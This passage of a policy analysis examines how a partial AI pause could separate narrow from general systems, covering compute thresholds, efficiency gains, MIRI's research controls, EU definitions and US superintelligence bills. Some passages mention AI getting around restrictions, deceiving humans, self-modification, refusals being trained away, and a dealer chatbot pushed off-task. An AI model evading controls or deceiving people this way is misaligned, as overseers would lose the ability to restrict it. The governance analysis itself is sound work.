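If training efficiency triples every year, it improves a hundredfold in 4.2 years. A run of 10²² FLOP, which anyone may do freely under MIRI's draft, would then produce a model as capable as one produced today by a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

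Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10²² FLOP to match today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 range) | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
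| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 3.3 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 range) | 2.8 years |

Later work suggests that small runs may improve more slowly than this. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested important inventions one by one and found that much of the historical gain came from the move to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. Small models had therefore gained much less than the headline rate implies. If this pattern continues, the unrestricted runs at the bottom of MIRI's scale will take longer to become dangerous, while runs just under 10²⁴ FLOP may improve faster.

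However, all these estimates describe research by humans. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' pacing plans, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks a cluster of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as early as 2027. He reasons that AI has already begun to solve open problems in mathematics and may do the same for deep learning. One advance as large as the transformer would use up nearly two of the 4.2 years at once, probably without warning.

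A regulator could lower the limits each year to compensate. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower them immediately for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China must agree. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think that they should not.

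Lower limits would also hurt narrow science. After three annual threefold cuts, the ban would begin at 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and training even the smaller version of Evo 2 would be illegal without an exemption. Biologists might need less compute by then, since many improvements to language models also work for models of proteins and DNA, but this is not guaranteed.

The other remedy is to slow the gains. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the 4.2 years would become nearly 18. This is why MIRI's draft combines limits on training with limits on research. A compute limit alone can work for a pause of a year or two, but a pause of decades also requires a rule about methods.

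### The 2023 executive order

The US government has already used different compute thresholds for different kinds of model. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about certain large models, including their training plans, safety test results and how they protected the weights. Until officials wrote a more detailed definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

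The order's two thresholds show that a rule can take account of what a model is trained on, although the order did not ban anything. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, announced in June 2024, used about ten times as much training compute as the biological threshold and about a hundredth as much as the general one.

The order set a stricter threshold for biology because its drafters worried that a biological model could help somebody design a pathogen. A partial pause on general AI would instead need a looser threshold for biology, because a model trained only on DNA is unlikely to become generally capable. If a government had both worries, ESM3 would need permission under the biosecurity rule and an exemption from the pause. The European Union's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP differently, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

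A threshold that depends on data also invites arguments about the data mixture. Because the order said "primarily", a developer could train a model on 45% biological sequences and 55% text, and the 10²⁶ limit would apply even if the model were better at biology and everything else.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

By early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as similar in structure. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer,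 Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

None of these bills is a pause, but each similarly depends on who defines "advanced" and how. The two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold that caused a public dispute was in a fourth text, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

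Sacks attacked the definition the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for companies truly at the frontier. InfoQ reports that on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that frontier models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ is 1% of the frontier. He called it an obsolete definition that the European Union had invented three years earlier.

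Sacks objected even more strongly to the draft's method of counting compute, which adds up all the training a model has received, including post-training. Presumably, a start-up that slightly adapted a published 10²⁵ FLOP model would therefore have to carry out risk assessments, pay for independent audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and a court could order it to stop. A large laboratory with one family of models can afford these fixed costs, but a small firm with many custom models cannot. Sacks concluded that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its competitors.

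In the essay Sacks was responding to, Amodei had written that this was never the company's intention, and that the regulation it supports applies only or mainly to frontier companies. Anthropic had also answered critics of its draft bill in October, but that dispute was largely about other matters. Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, did defend a threshold in the reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but it was the amount of harm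 that counts as a serious risk. Anthropic had copied that threshold from Californian law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Sacks's arithmetic is right. If a law is meant to supervise the leading companies, its threshold should rise as their training runs grow, or it will gradually cover everybody else. A pause, however, is meant to keep AI below some level of capability. As methods improve, reaching a given level takes less compute, so the threshold should fall. On the threefold estimate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of early 2023, or at least 25 times the training compute of GPT-4. Such a run may use only 1% of the compute of a frontier run and still produce a model more capable than anything the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop.

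His point about counting is harder to answer, and it also applies to SB 53, which counts the compute used in later training too. The European Commission's guidelines offer a partial solution. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This would spare nearly every start-up that adapts a published model. The same rule would be far too lenient for a pause, because the post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as the original training.

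## Limits on architectures, training data and methods

A limit on training compute weakens as researchers learn to do more with each operation, so a long pause also needs a rule about methods. The rule could cover a network's design, its training data, or research into new training techniques. MIRI's draft agreement relies mainly on restricting research.

### What MIRI's draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

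- Better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capability or greatly reduce the compute needed.
- Ways to train a model on scattered computers outside monitored sites, or to get around the compute limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The same article permits and encourages research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The article on training lists self-driving cars among the activities that the coalition's technical body may exempt from the compute limits. An exemption would let a car maker do a larger training run, but the draft does not explicitly allow the company to use a new training method.

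The condition about general abilities matters more than the examples. The research on simulated walking that led to PPO would probably have counted as robotics for a specific task. The condition would have excluded it only if somebody had foreseen that PPO would be used to train chat assistants.

A Research Controls division within the technical body would make these decisions, with a representative from each member country. It would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could proceed under monitoring, and prohibited work. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and move it when conditions change. Urgent changes would follow the same 30-day procedure as changes to the compute limits.

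### Why compute limits are not enough for MIRI

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. One is that efficiency steadily improves, by their estimate threefold a year. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall much faster. If it fell 60-fold a year, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match today's run of 10²⁴ FLOP after less than 14 months of progress, compared with 4.2 years at the threefold rate.

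Sudden jumps in capability are another reason for these limits. Regulators could watch a steady gain and adjust, but another invention like the transformer could arrive with little warning. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about methods that make much better use of post-training or of the computing done when a model runs. Such methods could improve existing large models without a new pretraining run for inspectors to stop.

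They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind today's leading models. The draft mentions brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms (which improve programs by mutation and selection) and the older approach of hand-written rules. Any of these might need far fewer chips, and chip controls would then hardly affect it.

As evidence that much better algorithms exist, Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times what someone would get through by reading during every waking hour for 80 years. This shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to discovering how to do it.

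### The approved-methods list

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and developers could use nothing else. The list would cover architectures, optimisers, ways of splitting text into tokens, the selection and generation of data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. It would not cover prompting or other techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged. Inspectors who found an unlisted method in the training code could refuse the run, and would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

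Requiring permission for anything new has a big advantage over judging projects by their likely results, because nobody has to predict whether a new optimiser for protein models will help language models.

But the list applies to using a method in fairly large runs, not to inventing it. The original transformer took far less compute to train than the list's threshold. A team working at the transformer's scale today could develop a new architecture without showing its code to anyone, and only the research ban would prohibit this.

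Approving a method for a narrow project could also make it available for general AI. The genome model Evo 2, for example, combines attention with layers derived from Hyena, the method for long sequences. If Hyena layers were not yet on the list and the technical body approved them for biologists, a developer could then use them to train a language model, up to 10²⁴ FLOP, because the draft's list names methods rather than uses. The technical body could prevent this by approving a method only for a particular kind of data, such as DNA.

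### Finding prohibited research

Nobody would inspect training code below 10²² FLOP, so governments would have to watch people and organisations instead. This is easier if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues give these rough figures:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
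| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The smallest group may be even smaller. David Luan said in 2025, when he headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

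Article IX proposes that the United States and China interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. Officials would also track where these people work, and auditors would be based inside organisations whose permitted projects closely resemble prohibited ones. The draft offers whistleblowers confidential channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them.

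A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first the council's only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, and the other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

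*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures but does not settle which research to prohibit. The measures include rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, advance registration of research plans, and tests for unexplained jumps in what a company's models can do. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready for use, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of about eight H100s.

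He therefore counts on the law to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become about 42 even at 10%. Progress would probably slow by less, since many researchers now duplicate each other's work and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas.

Regulators also learn less from counting researchers once AI systems do the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Copies of a model are much harder to find than people, especially if the model runs on a home computer. But monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person.

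### Architecture

A rule about architecture would be a poor way to separate narrow systems from general ones. Chat assistants, the protein model ESM-2, the folding program SimpleFold and the robot model RT-2 all use transformers. A ban on new transformers would stop all four kinds of project, but developers of general models could try newer recurrent networks.

A system's design helps to identify it as narrow when developers have built knowledge of the problem into that design. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates, for example, are impractical for long texts, so a regulator could permit them with little risk. But SimpleFold does well without them, and a rule that favoured specialised designs would put biologists who adopt a simpler one at a disadvantage.

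### Training data

Training data separate the two much better. ESM-2, for example, is narrow because it was trained only on amino-acid sequences. A rule that allowed large new models to train only on proteins, DNA or medical images would permit ESM-2, Evo 2 and Transpara, the mammogram reader. Inspectors could enforce it fairly easily, because MIRI's draft already gives them access to the data for every run that needs approval.

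The hard cases are narrow products that learn from general data. RT-2 relied on web images and text, and AlphaProof relied on a large body of code and mathematics. A strict rule on training data would have stopped the general training used for both systems.

A rule limiting training data would also not keep methods from spreading. Laboratories train protein and language models in much the same way, so they could test a new optimiser on proteins and later use it on text. The rule therefore cannot separate the research behind the models, even though it sorts the models themselves by what they can do.

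Companies have also tried to keep one skill out of a general model by removing the relevant data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, planning to publish the weights by 4 November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot took cybersecurity data out of the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises. It wanted to keep general programming skill without making freely available models better at hacking than they already were.

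Moonshot then measured how often the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Moonshot's released model kept 83% of the improvement over its predecessor, so it lost much less hacking skill from the removal than it gained from the rest of the training.

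One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes a lot of ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve, and the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. The removal may also have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the base had probably already learned about hacking. A model that had never seen such material might have done much worse.

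The Kimi result suggests that a partial pause would not work well if it allowed new general models whose training data left out everything about AI research. Such models would still learn programming and mathematics, which make up much of what AI research requires.

### Where the efficiency gains come from

Whether a regulator must restrict research on small computers depends partly on which inventions have made training more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the sources of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error.

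Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text added, the total saving was only about 76-fold in small runs.

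Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. For each design, the error that more compute can remove roughly follows

excess error = a × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, and a and α are constants for that design. If two designs have the same α, the better one saves the same factor at every scale. If the better design has a larger α, its advantage grows with compute. With invented values of 0.09 for the transformer and 0.08 for the LSTM, the saving would grow by about 1.8 times whenever the transformer's compute grew a hundredfold.

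The transformer did have the larger α. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated these savings:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Both depend on the size of the run. The balance between model size and data changed in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase the two in equal proportion.

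Ho and colleagues had judged gains that grow with scale to be negligible, but they inferred this from historical results rather than testing the designs side by side. The newer experiments are more direct evidence. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test data quality or reinforcement learning.

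*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two simple models. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

so that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. The opposite extreme is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where improving A beyond T achieves nothing until compute catches up. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it again to 20 adds nothing. If AI progress were like this, a firm compute limit would eventually make further research on algorithms useless.

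Another possible explanation in the same work, however, is that researchers found methods that suit large runs because companies kept increasing compute. If a pause capped compute, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and past experience would be weak evidence of how many exist.

Inventing a method for large runs may take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, or 1/250 of the amount MIRI would leave unmonitored.

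Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which can use much more compute. The compute used to develop each innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method may look unimpressive in a small run, so its inventors may not recognise its value.

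Given these findings, a regulator could reasonably leave small-scale research alone and prevent only large runs during a short pause at the frontier. That is much riskier in a long pause with MIRI's limits, because those limits are not small by the standard of these experiments. The 352-fold saving is for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring starts. Another invention like the transformer could therefore give most of that benefit in runs that nobody monitors. Inventions that help only in larger runs could still be used once the pause ended or somebody broke it.

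### Scientific freedom and surveillance

A ban on publishing and teaching a branch of computer science is a serious restriction on scientific freedom, and in the United States it may be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint", a government block on speech before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. If they are right, the US government could restrict trained models more easily than the papers that explain how to train them, although a research ban most needs to stop the papers.

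Scher and colleagues are not keen on restricting research either, but reply that they are describing what it would take to prevent superintelligence. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Safety research could easily suffer. Learning from human preferences, for example, was partly a safety project. A successor to it would count as a better method for training general-purpose systems, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether to stop it.

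*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It estimates that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. That estimate may be too optimistic, but even if it is right, 70 of the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would be undeterred, far more than the eight who wrote the transformer paper.

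Watching researchers also intrudes on their private lives. The version of *Article IX* on the book's website would let officials monitor their "employment status and whereabouts", while the version in the November 2025 report mentions only employment. That report says it aims for non-invasive checks, but Scher's later list includes monitoring software on work devices, sting operations and lie detectors. He notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He presents all of these as options to examine and says some may be undesirable.

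Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Their main reply is that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks the agreement would prevent it. It is much weaker for someone who doubts either, because researchers would lose freedom and privacy as soon as the agreement took effect, whether or not it worked.

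## Limits on the range of tasks a system can do

A rule about breadth restricts a system if it can do too many different things, whereas rules about methods and data concern how developers build it. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by narrow and general AI. The European Union already has a rule based on breadth in force, but it requires the companies it covers to document their models, not to stop them.

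### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks are enough or what counts as competent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the definition easier to apply by adding two signs that anyone can check. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these are that the model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and that it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

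By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters passes 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The law firm Freshfields points out that the final guidelines cover fewer models than the draft because they raised the threshold from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Freshfields adds that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong indicator of generality. That is sensible, because people can put almost any office task into words, while a program that outputs only wind speeds is useful for little besides forecasting.

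A model with both signs is still narrow if it can do only a few things competently, and a smaller model is general if it is broad enough. The guidelines give examples of models that all took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to the business news site PYMNTS, one trained on a broad range of text counts as general-purpose, but others that only transcribe speech or only read text aloud do not. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the reasoning that the transcription model is not general-purpose because transcribing speech is all it does well, even though it has both signs of a general-purpose model, generating text and exceeding the threshold.

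Models for weather forecasting, gaming and sharpening images can also exceed the threshold and still be narrow, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most weather and game-playing models would fall outside the definition anyway, because they don't generate language or turn text into pictures.

The guidelines also give sensible answers for the models that a compute limit has trouble with, assuming that officials do not count strings of DNA or amino-acid letters as text:

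| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Generates language, or pictures from text | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original translation transformer | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Yes | Narrow |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes | General |
| A transcription model (the guidelines' example) | 10²⁴ | Yes | Narrow |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | No | Narrow |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Narrow |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | General |

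Unlike MIRI's compute limit, the European definition classifies Qwen3-4B as general-purpose and ESM3 and Evo 2 as narrow, as most people would expect.

But much less depends on this classification in Europe than would under a pause. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that providers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and transparency requirements, with further duties for the largest models. A company that passes off a general model as narrow therefore avoids some paperwork. Under a pause, doing so would let it keep its product on the market, so it would presumably fight much harder over what counts as a "wide range" of tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) already describes the classification as vague, probably on purpose,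 so that it can keep up with the technology.

The Act's definition also leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A partial pause would have to cover those models. The first row of the table correctly describes the system, but the research behind it did more for general AI than any other project of its decade.

### Aguirre's three properties

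Breadth may not be enough to make a system dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines full AGI as a system with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He wants governments to prevent that combination and to encourage "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as people can control it. Besides caps on computing, he proposes strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, making them liable for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from that liability.

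Many existing systems have only one or two of the properties. Four real ones might rate as follows, though the ratings are rough:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Low: makes a prediction on request | Low: protein structures | Far beyond people at its one task |
| Waymo's robotaxi | High: drives with nobody at the wheel | Low: driving in selected areas | High, but only for driving |
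| ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 | Low: answers one message at a time | High | Below experts in most subjects |
| Claude in 2026, running as an agent | High: works for hours or days | High | Expert level at many tasks |

Only the last comes near the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. His test is therefore more permissive than one based on breadth alone, which would have stopped ChatGPT in 2022. It also explains why a fully autonomous car needn't worry people who fear losing control to AI.

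Autonomy is hard to regulate, however, because it depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. Developers turn a chat model into an agent by writing a loop that runs the model's commands, shows it the results and asks for the next step. Anyone who has the weights can write such a loop. If a regulator permitted a highly capable general model because it only answered questions, that decision would be safe only as long as nobody added a loop. Developers now also train models to work as agents, which makes them much better at it, but they could practise those training methods on permitted systems with a narrow scope.

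### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for doing without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people want AI to do particular things, and that a large collection of AI services could do them all. Each service would use a bounded amount of time and computing to perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a machine part or checking another service's design. Services that specialised in AI development would create new services as people needed them. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, and thought the collection could become superintelligent as a whole without any one system pursuing broad, long-term goals of its own.

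Drexler used translation to argue that a service in this sense can have broad knowledge and still perform a safely limited task. A good translator has to understand something of medicine, law and cooking to choose the right words, but its job is still to translate. If he is right, a rule about tasks could restrict narrow products less than a rule about training data. It could permit a robot like RT-2, which learned from web data to move objects around a kitchen, if someone could keep the underlying model from doing other tasks.

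Drexler acknowledged that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. A design service, for example, might produce a single drawing, plan a whole factory, or hire other services and run the project for a year. No particular step turns the service into an agent, and customers would often pay more for the longer job.

His model both helps and hurts the case for a partial pause. It suggests that people could get most of the benefits of AGI from bounded systems, so there is less reason to build AGI. But a regulator that judged each service separately could approve every one and end up with a collection that does everything AGI could do, including AI research. That might be acceptable to somebody whose main fear is a single agent with its own goals, but not to somebody who worries about the speed of progress or about what people might do with such abilities.

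### Bills against superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Because some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, the bill's definitions matter a lot.

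*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced covers less, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, because it requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. In both versions, a system also counts, however narrow its range of tasks, if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

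Suppose a model matches people at 40 of 100 kinds of cognitive work and beats them at 20 of those. It arguably meets the summary's definition, since 40 is a broad range, but it falls far short of the majority that the bill requires. Whether it qualifies also depends on whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Aguirre criticizes the phrase "human-level AI" for the same ambiguity.

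Sanders and Casar list no exception for narrow AI in their summary. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Most narrow systems would fall outside the pause even without an exception, because they cannot outdo people in most domains and the pause covers only systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is more than was used to train the largest Evo 2 model.

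Another provision could still apply to them. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six in the bill, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

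A system can have several of these capabilities without being broad. A narrow biological model might help someone design a pathogen. The poker program Libratus bluffed its human opponents, which counts as deceiving humans on a literal reading, though a court would probably not read the term so literally.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, makes a stronger point about general models. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the leading models already have two traits that the bill forbids, so it would outlaw those models. Some supporters would welcome that, but the temporary pause would then have little effect, since a ban would already cover most of the models that the pause is meant for.

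ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a similar law for the United Kingdom. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligence in the country, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start the process for Britain to lead negotiations on an international agreement. ControlAI's short announcement, *UK ASI Draft Bill*, does not define superintelligence or mention an exception for narrow AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, has introduced the draft as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

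Unlike the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, both bills thus include rules about what comes before superintelligence. These rules matter more than the ban to a laboratory planning its next experiments.

### What counts as one task

Officials have to decide what counts as one task before they can say whether a system does a few tasks or many. A program that translates between 100 languages does one task, or 9,900 if translating from each language into each of the others counts separately. MuZero played 60 games, which could count as 60 tasks or as one.

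A regulator could fix a list of tasks and define breadth as

breadth = (tasks on which the system scores at least c) / (tasks on the list)

where c is the score that counts as competent. The result then depends heavily on c. If a model scores above 50% on eight tasks out of ten but above 80% on only three of them, its breadth is 0.8 with the lower pass mark and 0.3 with the higher one. It depends on the list as well, because a list with many kinds of translation on it would make a translation program look broad.

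Breadth can still be a useful criterion. Laws often set a sharp limit on something continuous, such as a driver's speed, and AlphaFold and Claude are so far apart that any reasonable list of tasks would separate them. Scientific assistants, programming tools and robots that follow spoken instructions fall in between and are harder to classify. Companies would want to keep developing these products more than most others during a pause, so they would have good reason to design them to stay just below the limit.

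A regulator could measure the range of a chess program by counting the tasks in its training, but this would not work for a language model. In pretraining, a language model has only one task, predicting the next token, yet it becomes able to do thousands of others. The variety of its training data gives some indication of this range beforehand, but a regulator cannot count the tasks reliably until the model exists.

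### Combined tools and disguised models

Combining several narrow systems can also produce a broad one. In 2023 researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft built HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT broke a request into steps, picked a specialised model for each step from a public library, ran the models and wrote up the result. The combined system could work with pictures, speech and video, which ChatGPT could not do alone at the time.

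In that case, the component that coordinated the specialised models was itself a general model. An ordinary program could have called the same models, but only in combinations its programmer had foreseen. A regulator might therefore focus on the coordinator and treat whatever it controls as part of one system. This would work less well if existing general models stayed legal during a pause, because anyone could use one to coordinate new narrow systems that had each passed inspection. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into sophisticated systems, and welcomes this if humans keep oversight of the whole. An inspector could not check that condition by examining each tool separately, because it depends on how people use the tools.

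Conversely, companies can sell a general model as a narrow product. In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website found that its sales assistant, which ran on ChatGPT, would write computer code. The dealer had bought a tool for selling cars, but only the tool's instructions were specific to that task.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, regardless of how a company puts it on the market. The early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill went further. Its phrase about easy modification would also cover a model trained to refuse everything outside its official job, since a little further training can often remove such refusals. But it is hard to say which modifications count as easy. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 fairly easily, but hardly anyone else could have done it.

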